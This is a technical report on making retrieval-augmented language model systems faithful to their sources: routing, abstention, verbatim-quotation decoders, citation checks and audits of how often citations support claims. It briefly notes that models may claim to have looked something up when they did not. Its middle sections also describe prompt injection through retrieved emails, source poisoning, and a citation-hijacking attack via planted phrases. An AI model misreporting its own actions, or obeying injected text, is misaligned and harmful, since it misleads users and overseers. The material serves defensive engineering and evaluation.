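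This suggests that the builder's code should turn placeholders, empty fields and cut-off data into explicit errors before the model reads them. Sethi and colleagues expect this to help but did not test it. They found that instructing the model to start each reply with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%.

### Four remedies

A builder can fix the routing in code instead of letting the model choose the source. The distributor could send every question from its sales screen to `stock_available`. This guarantees which source the system consults, but the system would answer a question about the value of everything in the warehouse from the wrong table. A classifier that picks the source from the question's wording would let the system cover more questions, but it could choose the wrong source, just as the model could.

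With *forced tool use*, the software requires the model to call a tool before it answers, so the model can't skip the call. The model can still pick the wrong tool or ignore the result, as Sethi and colleagues' forced calls show. Forced calls also waste time when no tool is needed, such as when a user asks the model to reword its previous answer.

The software can instead let the model choose and refuse to release any answer not backed by a tool call. It has to check its own log of executed calls, because the model may write that it looked something up when it didn't. This guarantees that some call succeeded, but it also blocks harmless answers that needed no source. A stricter rule would also require each value in the answer to appear in a result. Builders should test such filters against a simple baseline, because a filter that refuses many answers will stop some wrong ones by chance. Gurram's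 rule-based monitor reduced wrong answers, but no more than refusing the same number of answers at random.

Showing the user which source the system consulted can expose these errors, though it does not prevent them. If the software prints "60 units on hand, including reserved stock" from its log, a salesperson may notice the problem. As long as the software writes the label, it is guaranteed to match the call. The label also shows which of the two tables the system chose, which the user would otherwise not see. It only helps, however, if the user reads it and knows what it means.

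These remedies work well together. For the distributor's common questions about stock, I would not rely on the model at all, because fixed routing and a printed label take little effort. For open-ended questions, the model has to choose the source or tool, so checking the log matters more.

### Declining to answer

Even with the right tool, the source may not settle the question. The system should then *abstain*, that is, decline to answer and ideally say why.

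The most common mistake is to misread an empty result. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the query finds no match in the allergy table. As with missing links in a knowledge graph, the faithful answer is "No penicillin allergy is recorded", not "The patient has no penicillin allergy", unless the table is certain to be complete. The result may also be empty because the query used a term that isn't defined in the source, as with `vice_president`.

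Models often fail to recognize that a wrong argument caused an empty result. In Li and colleagues' tests, 94 runs ended with such a result. In 41% of them the model told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. It tried another value in 11 runs and never found one that worked. Running the query again without the filter can show whether the filter is the problem, but the system shouldn't report the unfiltered total as the answer. Code can also print a fixed sentence, such as "No matching record in the allergy table as of 9:00", whenever a query returns no rows.

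Sometimes the question itself is flawed. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,800 answerable database questions with a flawed version that contradicts itself, asks for data the database lacks, or is ambiguous. One flawed question asked about the "person with id 5" in a database where "person" could mean more than one thing, and a model assumed it meant an actor without saying so. The researchers tested 16 models with three different instructions.

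| Instruction | Flaws detected | Valid questions for which the model wrote a query |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% |

With the plain instruction, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. The last row shows that models readily act on a false warning. When told that valid questions were flawed, Qwen3.5-397B wrote a query for only 0.4% of them. The middle instruction looks like the best of the three, but it helped little with ambiguity. With it, the models detected 97.2% of self-contradictory questions but only 24.2% of ambiguous ones. An ambiguous question contains nothing impossible, so a model can pick one reading and answer.

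Health records show the same pattern. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests checkers on 4,200 questions about three hospital databases and pairs each question with a proposed query. The checker must approve or correct the query, or label the question ambiguous or unanswerable. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a two-stage checker that first classified the question caught 93.0% of the unanswerable ones, but it also rejected 18.7% of the answerable questions whose queries were already correct. A single-pass checker rejected 0.5% of those but caught only 70.7% of the unanswerable ones.

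Which checker is better depends on what users ask. Half of the questions in SCARE are ambiguous or unanswerable, which is probably far more than in a working hospital. If 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the rest were answerable with correct queries, the two-stage checker would stop 93 unanswerable questions and about 168 answerable ones, while the single-pass checker would stop about 71 unanswerable questions and 5 answerable ones.

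Every method in the main comparison caught only 32% to 39% of ambiguous questions. They missed questions such as "Albumin?" and requests for patients with "sufficient data". A builder can put a list of known ambiguous terms in the code and make the system ask what the user means when one appears. This avoids relying on the model's judgement, but only for the terms on the list.

### Stale, incomplete and altered sources

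This report has so far assumed that the source is correct. *RITE* (2026) defines a silent error as a wrong value that fits the schema and raises no error, and lists stale data as an example. If the distributor's stock table was last updated on Friday, a query on Monday returns Friday's figure in a valid format.

Code can catch some of these problems. It can reject any record older than a set limit, if the timestamps are right. It can also compare the number of rows received with the total the source reports, which reveals a truncated result but not a record that nobody entered. A digital signature can show that a document hasn't changed since someone approved it, but not that it was true at the time.

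Someone may also alter a source deliberately, which is called *poisoning*. If they change a safe pressure in a manual from 6 bar to 9, a faithful system will report 9 bar. It can quote the altered line exactly and cite the right page, and every check that compares the answer with the manual will pass.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often models repeat false answers from a search tool when no guarantee prevents it. They replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible false ones, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, 14 models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a smaller set, and these models repeated about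 half of the false answers.

A system guaranteed to be faithful would have repeated all of them. Yang and colleagues found that telling models to verify results reduced the problem, but this works by letting the model reject claims in its source. A builder who wants both properties has to protect the source, for example by limiting who can edit it, or have the system report the source's claim and add a separate warning.

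### Hidden instructions and fixed plans

A poisoned source can supply a false value, and it can also change which tool call the model makes next, because the model reads retrieved text in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. This is called *prompt injection*. For example, a supplier's email might contain the line "Stock figures have moved to the archive table", and the model might then query the archive even though it is the wrong table. The call would still be valid, and the answer would be faithful to the archive's contents.

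One defence is to fix the sequence of calls before the system reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how a design called CaMeL does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes the sequence as a short program. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a second model extracts it but can't change the program. The software labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each call.

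If the software works correctly, nothing in a document can add a step to the plan. But a plan may contain branches, such as "if the supplier has stock, check delivery dates; otherwise, search for another supplier". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, points out that untrusted text can still determine which branch runs.

The labels provide a second guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its example, a recipient's address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted wherever it goes, so a policy can block a sensitive call that uses it. The labels only help if the system checks every argument. *SPA* (2026) notes that another design, f-secure, protects the plan but does not check the arguments of every call.

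A planner that can't read the documents can't adapt to something unexpected in them, such as a note that a product has a new code. A fixed plan also doesn't guarantee that the data is true. Suppose the distributor's plan is to take a product code from a customer's email, look up the available stock and report it. Text hidden in the email can't make the system send the customer list to a stranger, because the plan contains no such step. But it can lead the second model to extract P-44 instead of P-40, and the system will then report the exact stock of the wrong pump.

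## Quoting sources word for word

If an email contains only the product code P-40 and a model extracts P-44, the model has made a copying error. Software can rule out such errors by restricting the model to text that appears in the source, much as it can restrict a field to listed values. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes an early system, GopherCite, whose decoder allowed only tokens that continued a passage from the input documents when the model was quoting. This guarantees that the quoted words appear in those documents, but the model still controls when to quote and where each quote starts and stops.

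### How a decoder copies

Researchers at the University of Toulouse and Airbus Protect developed Constrained Hybrid Decoding for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where answers must match certified manuals. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes the decoder's two modes. The model writes freely in standard mode until an opening bracket switches the decoder to copying mode, and a closing bracket switches it back, so one answer can mix the model's own words with quotations from several passages.

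Let v₁ … vₙ be the tokens written since the opening bracket, C the retrieved passages and V the model's vocabulary. The copying rule permits these next tokens:

F = { v ∈ V : v₁ … vₙ v is a continuous run of tokens in some passage in C }

The model may also write the closing bracket at any point. The decoder masks everything else, including the end token, so the model can't end its answer mid-quotation. If F is empty because the passage has ended, the decoder writes the closing bracket itself.

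To find F, the software builds a suffix tree from the retrieved passages. This tree has a path starting at every token, so a quotation can begin anywhere in the text, whereas every path in a prefix tree of article titles starts at the beginning of a title.

Suppose a manual contains the sentences "Close valve B before the pump starts. Close valve C after the pump stops." A user asks when to close valve C.

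| Output so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|
| `[` | any token in the manual, or `]` |
| `[Close` | `valve` or `]` |
| `[Close valve` | `B`, `C` or `]` |
| `[Close valve C` | `after` or `]` |
| `[Close valve C after the pump` | `stops` or `]` |

In the last row, the mask blocks `starts`. The phrase "the pump starts" appears in the manual, but the whole quotation has to match a single run of text, so the model can't write "Close valve C before the pump starts". The model could still have chosen `B` in the third row, and the decoder would then have copied the instruction for the wrong valve word for word.

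### What the constraint achieved

The researchers tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions: two medical, one general and one about aerospace. For comparison, they asked the models to put quotations in brackets without any constraint. They measured the share of bracketed quotations that appeared verbatim in the context.

| Model | Quotations written freely | Copying enforced |
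|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.639 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.871 | 1.000 |

These are averages over the four sets. The lowest score without the constraint was 0.371, for Mistral-Nemo on questions about medical documents. With the constraint, every score was between 0.981 and 1.000.

The remaining failures seem to come from the switch between modes. Some vocabularies have tokens that combine an opening bracket with the next character, such as `[S`. The decoder switched modes only at a bracket on its own, so after a combined token it stayed in standard mode and the model wrote the quotation without constraints. The researchers suggest adding special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of a quotation. This would also help with documents that contain brackets, since a quotation currently has to end at the first closing bracket in the source. A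 simpler fix is to block all the combined tokens in standard mode.

Forcing the models to copy from the source did little to help them choose the right words. On the aerospace questions, when the models saw only the relevant passage, 19% to 40% of their quotations exactly matched the reference answer, within two percentage points of the rates without the constraint. With four distracting passages added, the constraint raised Mistral-Nemo's share of verbatim quotations from 75% to 99%, but the share matching the reference fell from 30% to 26%. Some mismatches are harmless, because a correct quotation with one extra word counts as a mismatch.

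The constraint had little effect on fluency, at least as measured by overlap with reference answers. Each model's average score changed by 0.011 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The constraint had a larger effect on speed. Answers about the medical documents, which averaged 831 tokens, took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with the constraint and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds without it. On the aerospace questions, it added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds with one passage and about 3.5 seconds with five. The questions were the same, so most of the delay probably comes from building or searching a larger tree. Developers whose documents rarely change could build the trees in advance.

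### Where a quotation should stop

A copying mask doesn't determine where a quotation should end. Every shorter piece of a source passage also appears in the source, so the mask lets the model stop at any point or continue to the end of the document.

*When Copying Is Hard* tests how well models reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, blocks of code, and random strings that look like encryption keys. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model tested without extra training, reproduced 99.2% of the random strings exactly but completed only 56.0% of the contract tasks without an error. It could clearly copy characters, but the contract tasks also required it to find the requested clauses, include every heading and numbered subclause, and put the text into JSON.

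The smaller models made errors both inside quotations and at their ends. In one case, a model changed a capital P to a lower-case p in the middle of a key. In another, it was supposed to copy a laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence. Models also often ran past the end of the requested passage.

To see why, the researchers compared the model's score for the next source token with its score for the strongest alternative. When the model copied correctly, the source token usually scored much higher. Errors clustered where the two scores were close. The source token scored slightly lower than the alternative when the model drifted from the text, and slightly higher when the model copied for too long. Raising the score of every source token would therefore prevent some of the drift but make the model copy for too long more often.

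The CopyGen system trains small additional networks that determine when to copy from the source and for how long. One of them uses the model's internal state to raise or lower the score of each source token. Across three small models, CopyGen increased the share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%. A simple mask that permitted only text consistent with the source scored 51.6%, no better than using no mask.

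That mask scored zero on the contracts, where the clauses had to go inside JSON strings. JSON represents a line break or quotation mark in a string with a code that starts with a backslash, so even a perfect copy can look different from the source. A builder who wants quotations inside JSON has to decode the string before comparing it with the source.

CopyGen gives no guarantee, because the model can still write any token when the system rejects a proposed copy. On the contracts, it raised the average score only from 13.7% to 23.6%. Fine-tuning the models on 658 contract examples raised their scores to between 90% and 99%, which suggests that they mostly needed to learn what a complete answer looks like.

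A builder can avoid many of these errors by deciding in advance where quotations may start and stop. *Lark Grammar*, which documents a format that the XGrammar engine accepts, describes a rule that permits any consecutive run from a list of text chunks. If each chunk is a sentence, the model can't end a quotation halfway through one. The rule also accepts an empty quotation, so the builder has to add a separate requirement for at least one chunk.

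An even simpler method is to number the sentences, have the model return the numbers, and use ordinary code to paste in the text. This also works with commercial models, since a schema can restrict the numbers to those that exist. The quotation is exact even if the model is bad at copying, though the model can still choose the wrong sentence.

### Real quotations from the wrong place

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared three ways to get quotations from two open models. The models had to follow each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim passage of 20 to 512 characters. In the first method, the model only received instructions. In the second, the decoder enforced the format and the wording. In the third, the model wrote freely, and software then replaced each inexact quotation with the most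 similar passage in the cited document if the two shared at least 70% of their distinct words.

The table shows how closely the quotations matched the passages marked as the right evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Model | Instructions only | Constrained decoding | Alignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (ASQA) | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| General (ASQA) | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
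| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| Expert (ExpertQA) | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Expert (ExpertQA) | Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Alignment did better than constrained decoding in every row, though sometimes only slightly. In one example, a source sentence contained the phrase "culturally responsible learning environments", and the model wrote "responsive" instead. The constrained decoder would have rejected the attempt and started again, but the alignment software found the source sentence and restored "responsible".

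Even so, most scores are low. On the biomedical and expert questions, no method scored above 31. Some passages outside the marked evidence may have supported the claims equally well, but the models clearly had more trouble finding the right passage than copying it.

Enforcing the format made the models quote more often. On biomedical yes-or-no questions, the share of answers with a citation rose from 35.6% with instructions alone to 90.4% with constrained decoding. Enforcing the format also made the models fail more often. After repeated invalid attempts, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents, which happened for 56.6% of the general questions with constrained decoding and 41.7% with alignment, compared with 0.2% with instructions alone.

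The models also favoured documents near the start of the context. Each biomedical question came with five documents, so the first two would receive 40% of citations if these were spread evenly. They received 81.8% with instructions alone, 82.3% with alignment and 83.9% with constrained decoding. None of the methods corrects this bias, because a quotation from the first document is as valid as one from the fifth. Builders can test for the bias by asking the same question with the documents in a different order.

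### Blocking bad quotations or rejecting them

As with a grammar, a builder can instead check the finished text. The builder searches the source for each quotation and removes or regenerates any that isn't there. This guarantees as much as a mask only if the search requires an exact match.

The best current models rarely fail this check. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions, with instructions to support each claim with a verbatim quotation from medical guidelines. Gemini 3.8 Flash copied 100% of its quotations exactly, Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% and GPT-5.4 copied 94.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 copied only 44.8%.

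Many of Haiku's errors were trivial. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations that differed from the source only in details such as capital letters, spacing, dash style or missing reference numbers, Haiku's rate rose to 68.7% and GPT-5.4's to 97.4%. Such tolerance is useful, but ignoring capital letters makes "5 mW" (milliwatts) match "5 MW" (megawatts). The software should therefore use tolerant matching only to locate the passage, then print the text exactly as it appears in the source.

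Their rules for ellipses are riskier. They accept a quotation with gaps if its fragments appear in the source in the right order, but they ignore fragments of fewer than ten characters. If a guideline states, "This drug is not recommended for patients with kidney disease," the quotation "This drug is … recommended for patients with kidney disease" would pass. So would "This drug is … safe … for patients with kidney disease", because "safe" is too short to check. Most of the models hardly ever used ellipses, so a builder can forbid them without losing much.

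Checks based on overall similarity are even worse. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. If the passage is "Do not open the valve while the pump is running" and the model leaves out "not", the similarity is still about 0.96. The method also compares the quotation with the entire passage, so a perfect copy of one sentence from a long passage would get a low score.

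Using another model to check quotations is also a mistake. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers altered legal citations so that they pointed to the wrong page of the right case. When a passage quoted the case directly and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the altered citation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A plain text search of the cited page would have caught that 92%. A search of the whole case might have found the words elsewhere and accepted the citation.

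The choice between blocking and rejecting depends mainly on how often the model misquotes. If an answer contains four quotations and each passes or fails independently, GPT-5.4's pass rate of 97.4% means all four would pass in about 90% of answers, so the system would need 1.1 attempts on average. At Haiku's 68.7%, only 22% of answers would pass, and the system would need 4.5 attempts. The system can reduce this repeated work by asking again for only the failed quotations.

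Rejection is therefore the better choice for a strong model, and usually the only option if the provider doesn't give access to the decoder. Constrained decoding makes more sense for a small model that the builder runs locally, especially if the answer has to appear as the model writes it.

Rejection also lets the system log failed matches, which may show that the model was writing from memory or had misread the source. A mask hides these errors. If the model is about to write "Close valve C before the pump starts", the mask forces it to write something else, and the result looks like any other quotation. The mask can't correct the model's own sentence beside the quotation, which may still tell the user to close the valve before the pump starts. Alignment can hide the same problem unless the software records every replacement.

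A builder who constrains the decoder should still run the text search afterwards. The search takes almost no time and catches quotations that escape the constraint when a fused token prevents the decoder from switching to copying mode.

### How an exact quotation can mislead

Suppose a maintenance manual contains this sentence: "The supplier states that the pump can run dry for ten minutes if the seal is new, but we do not recommend running it dry." Each of the following quotations appears in that sentence character for character.

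| Quotation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "recommend running it dry" | The word "not", which reverses the advice |
| "the pump can run dry for ten minutes" | The condition that the seal is new |
| "the pump can run dry for ten minutes if the seal is new" | That this is the supplier's view, which the manual goes on to advise against |

All three would pass a text search, and a copying mask would permit them. The last is the hardest for a reader to notice because it is long, specific and grammatically complete.

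Quoting whole sentences prevents these errors, but the missing information is sometimes outside the sentence. The next sentence might limit the advice to pumps made after 2020, or the heading might read "Withdrawn procedures". Software can help by showing the heading and the sentences on either side of the quotation. If the system allows partial sentences, code can also flag a quotation when the rest of its sentence contains a word such as "not", "unless", "if" or "states". This would flag all three quotations above, but it would also flag many harmless ones and miss any qualification that uses none of the listed words.

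If very short quotations are allowed, a model can also join real fragments with its own words, as in "The pump [can run dry] whenever [the seal is new]". Both fragments are in the manual, but "whenever" is not, and the manual's ten-minute limit is missing. A minimum quotation length makes this harder, and requiring whole sentences prevents it within the quotation marks. Neither rule restricts the text around the quotations, so the model's claims may still go further than the source. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that they fully supported only 37.1%.

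## Requiring a citation for every claim

Many systems put a marker such as [2] after each sentence to point to a retrieved passage, without quoting it. Software can guarantee that every sentence has a marker and that every marker points to a real passage. But builders can only estimate how often the passage supports the sentence and how often the system relied on the passage to write it.

### What code can enforce

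Suppose a system retrieves two passages from a pump manual. Passage 1 is "Close valve C after the pump stops" and passage 2 is "Replace the seal every 2,000 hours". The builder can write a schema in which the answer is a list of items, each with a sentence and at least one passage number, and the only numbers allowed are 1 and 2. With a mask, the model can't leave out a citation or cite a passage that wasn't retrieved. If the provider doesn't support such a schema, code can check the finished answer and reject it if it breaks either rule.

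The sentence "Close valve C before the pump starts [1]" follows both rules but contradicts the passage it cites. A marker can also cover more than its source supports. "Close valve C after the pump stops and drain the tank [1]" contains two instructions, but only one is in the manual. The model may also put three sentences into a field meant for one. Code can catch this by splitting the text into sentences, but then the guarantee depends on how that code defines a sentence.

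With a small model, many answers may have to be rejected. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one marker per sentence and had to discard between 9% and 30% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, depending on the set of questions. The rate was highest on web passages, where the answers were longer.

Requiring a citation marker can cause a false citation. If neither passage supports a sentence but the schema requires a 1 or a 2, the model has to pick one, as the insurer's schema forced a choice between "approved" and "denied". Khan and Bhuyan prompted the model to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer, and the model did so for 17% to 37% of questions. A builder can also exempt a few fixed sentences from the rule, such as "The manual does not cover this."

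### Citation features in commercial interfaces

In May 2026, the *Citations* page for Anthropic's citation feature stated that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In a sample notebook, Anthropic adds that the feature won't cite a document or location that the developer did not provide.

The guarantee is possible because software, not Claude, copies the cited text from the document. The software first splits each document into sentences, or uses blocks the developer has defined. Claude writes its citations in an internal format, and the software converts each one into the position of the text to copy. The position is a range of characters in plain text and a range of pages in a PDF. The feature can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

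However, the feature doesn't require citations, and an answer can mix cited and uncited text. Anthropic's current *Citations* page tells developers who extract fields from a document to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface "doesn't guarantee either". It also warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations. In May, the interface rejected any request that combined citations with an enforced schema. The current page suggests asking for one line per field and parsing the lines, so the developer's own code has to enforce the format.

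OpenAI's *Citation formatting* guide leaves more to the developer. It provides a marker format, suggested instructions such as "Never invent source IDs", and code that extracts the markers from the answer. An instruction can't prevent an invented ID, so the developer's code has to look up every ID and reject the ones it doesn't find. The guide recommends markers similar to those OpenAI's models were trained on, because unfamiliar formats lead to errors, especially on complex tasks. It also recommends citing whole blocks of text by default, since line numbers are harder for the model. For answers based on web searches, OpenAI's *Web search* feature by default includes links to the pages it found.

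In Google's search feature for Gemini, the model decides whether to search. If it does, the response includes a list of web pages and a record of which pages go with which parts of the answer. Google's sample code for displaying the links skips any page number that is not on the list. This avoids a broken link, but it may leave a sentence without a citation, and the developer gets no error. A system that guarantees a citation for every sentence should reject the answer instead.

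None of these providers guarantees that the cited text supports the claim. OpenAI's guide includes accurate representation of the source only as one of its suggested prompt instructions.

### Checking support with an entailment model

Builders can check support with an entailment model, which reads a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built one into a system with three stages:

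1. A language model answers the question from five passages and cites them. Software splits the answer into statements, and the entailment model compares each statement with the passages it cites. The system discards every statement that fails.
2. The language model considers each passage separately and, if the passage seems useful, writes an answer from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too, and software adds the passage's number to those that pass.
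3. The language model merges the remaining statements into a fluent answer.

The check runs the entailment model φ on each statement s and its cited text p, and φ(p, s) is either true or false. If a statement cites several passages, p is all of them joined together. Unlike a grammar checker, which applies an exact rule, φ is a trained model that makes mistakes. The builder can guarantee that every checked statement passed φ, but not that its cited text supports it.

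Suppose 20 out of 100 claims lack support. The entailment model rejects 16 of them, but also wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 supported claims. That leaves 76 claims, 4 of which (about 5%) lack support. If errors are independent, an answer with ten of these claims has a 58% chance of being fully supported.

Qian and colleagues tested VeriCite with Llama3-8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. They used an F1 score from 0 to 100 that penalises both unsupported statements and citations that don't help. VeriCite scored 77.7, compared with 69.5 for simply prompting the model to cite sources. Without the entailment check, the score fell to 68.9, but the answers were just as accurate. Even with the check, about 19% of the statements in the final answers lacked support from their citations.

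Some of those errors may come from the third stage, in which the model rewrites the statements after they have passed the check. The model is instructed to preserve their meaning, but the rewritten text isn't checked. A builder should therefore also run the entailment model on the final text, or print the checked statements without merging them.

Claims that draw on several passages are much harder. On MuSiQue, whose questions typically require two to four steps of reasoning, VeriCite scored only 21.3 with the same model. Qian and colleagues suggest that selecting evidence from one passage at a time may not suit such questions.

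The score also depends on the checker. On 200 ASQA questions, it was 80.1 with the entailment model, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama3-8B checked its own output. Automatic citation scores often come from entailment models too, so the grader may miss the same errors as the checker.

A checker also needs enough text to judge whether a citation supports a claim. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about the Great Barrier Reef. The sentence that answers the question begins, "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981, the reef faces threats", which doesn't identify the reef. A strict checker would reject this correct citation, while a lenient one might accept the same sentence as evidence about a different reef. Giving the checker the whole paragraph solves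 this, and the user also needs to see the reef's name.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial checker that scores how well a list of facts supports an answer. The developer sets a citation threshold between 0 and 1; the default is 0.6. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations, so no setting eliminates both missing and weak ones.

### Audits of systems that cite

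*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a set of 130 questions. The models researched the questions on the web and wrote reports with links. Software matched each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
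|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The pages GPT-5.4 cited supported fewer than half of its claims, but a reader who only clicked the links would conclude that its citations, like those of other models, were excellent.

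The support figures may be somewhat too low because the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported. If several sentences came before a link, the software also applied the link to all of them, although it may have belonged only to the last one. Requiring a marker after every sentence would remove this ambiguity.

Support fell when the models searched more. With at most 2 tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts when they combine many sources. Builders should therefore measure support at the search depth their system will use.

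*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. A system that only accepts markers for passages it has retrieved cannot make this error. The paper also mentions an earlier evaluation in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. These rates are much higher than those Onweller and colleagues found, so a support rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions and grading rules used.

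*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited search engines and research agents, including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and found that the sources they listed did not support large fractions of their statements. Earlier work by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), cited by Chen and colleagues, also found that answers with citations can contain unsupported statements.

A poor source can also fully support a claim. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and an AI-detection tool flagged some of the pages they cited as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the builder still has to judge a source's quality separately from whether it supports the claim.

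### How four words can move a citation

None of these audits measures reliance. Wallat and colleagues tested for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere developed for answering from documents. They gave the model questions with five Wikipedia passages each, took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. A phrase without context adds no information, so the model shouldn't cite a passage for containing it.

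When the phrase was added to a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model cited that passage in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages that the model had cited for something else and 12% for random passages. These rates count only answers in which the original phrase appeared again.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with four planted words and added a control, which measures how often the model cites the same passage without them:

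effect of planting = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | words absent)

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
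| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

Without the control, the 84.1% in the last row would be misleading evidence that the planted words attracted citations. The researchers chose these passages because the model already cited them somewhere in its answer, and it cited them less often after the planting. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim that the words came from, planting had a positive effect of 13.0 points, though this rests on just 69 cases.

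In the first row, the control is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picked the most probable token, so it would give its original answer again. The planted words therefore account for all of the 14.0%. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the rate is much lower on web text because of the type of text or because the answers are longer.

The control doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues' rate was so much higher. They counted only answers that repeated the phrase, which explains part of the gap, but counting every answer would still give a rate of at least 36%. Another reason may be that Command R+ wrote an answer without citations and then a second version with them. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a similar default mode, in which the model finishes its answer before adding any citations. Cohere chose this so that the citations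 line up precisely with the final text, but a citation added afterward can't show what the model relied on while writing.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers. None was measurably better than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on web text. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The agents also received fixed passages instead of searching for their own. Still, the result makes sense because the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited.

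Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for the moved citations. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This explanation doesn't fit their Heath Ledger example very well, because the planted words, "Heath Ledger plays the", leave out the role. But they didn't check a sample of cases by hand, so we don't know how often each explanation applies.

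Someone who can edit a source may be able to attract citations to it by asking the system a common question, copying a few words of its answer into their own page, and waiting for the system to retrieve that page. The answer would stay the same, but the citation might move from a medical journal to a shop that sells supplements. The marker would still be valid, and an entailment check might pass because the page now contains the right words. Khan and Bhuyan tested only small models, so we can't infer from their rates how often this would work on a commercial service. Unlike ordinary poisoning, this attack leaves the answer correct, so tests that only grade answers would miss it.

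### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied which parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determine whether it adds a citation. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied individual internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

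The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. Both runs had the word "Uganda" in the question, but swapping the model's internal values for that word was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore decide whether to cite through a process partly separate from finding the answer. This fits the planting results, where a few matching words could move a citation.

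The researchers could also change how often the model cited. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But across the full set of questions, the strengthening also produced slightly more unwarranted citations. On questions that required several documents, the model cited exactly the right ones only 2.4% of the time, up from 0.1%.

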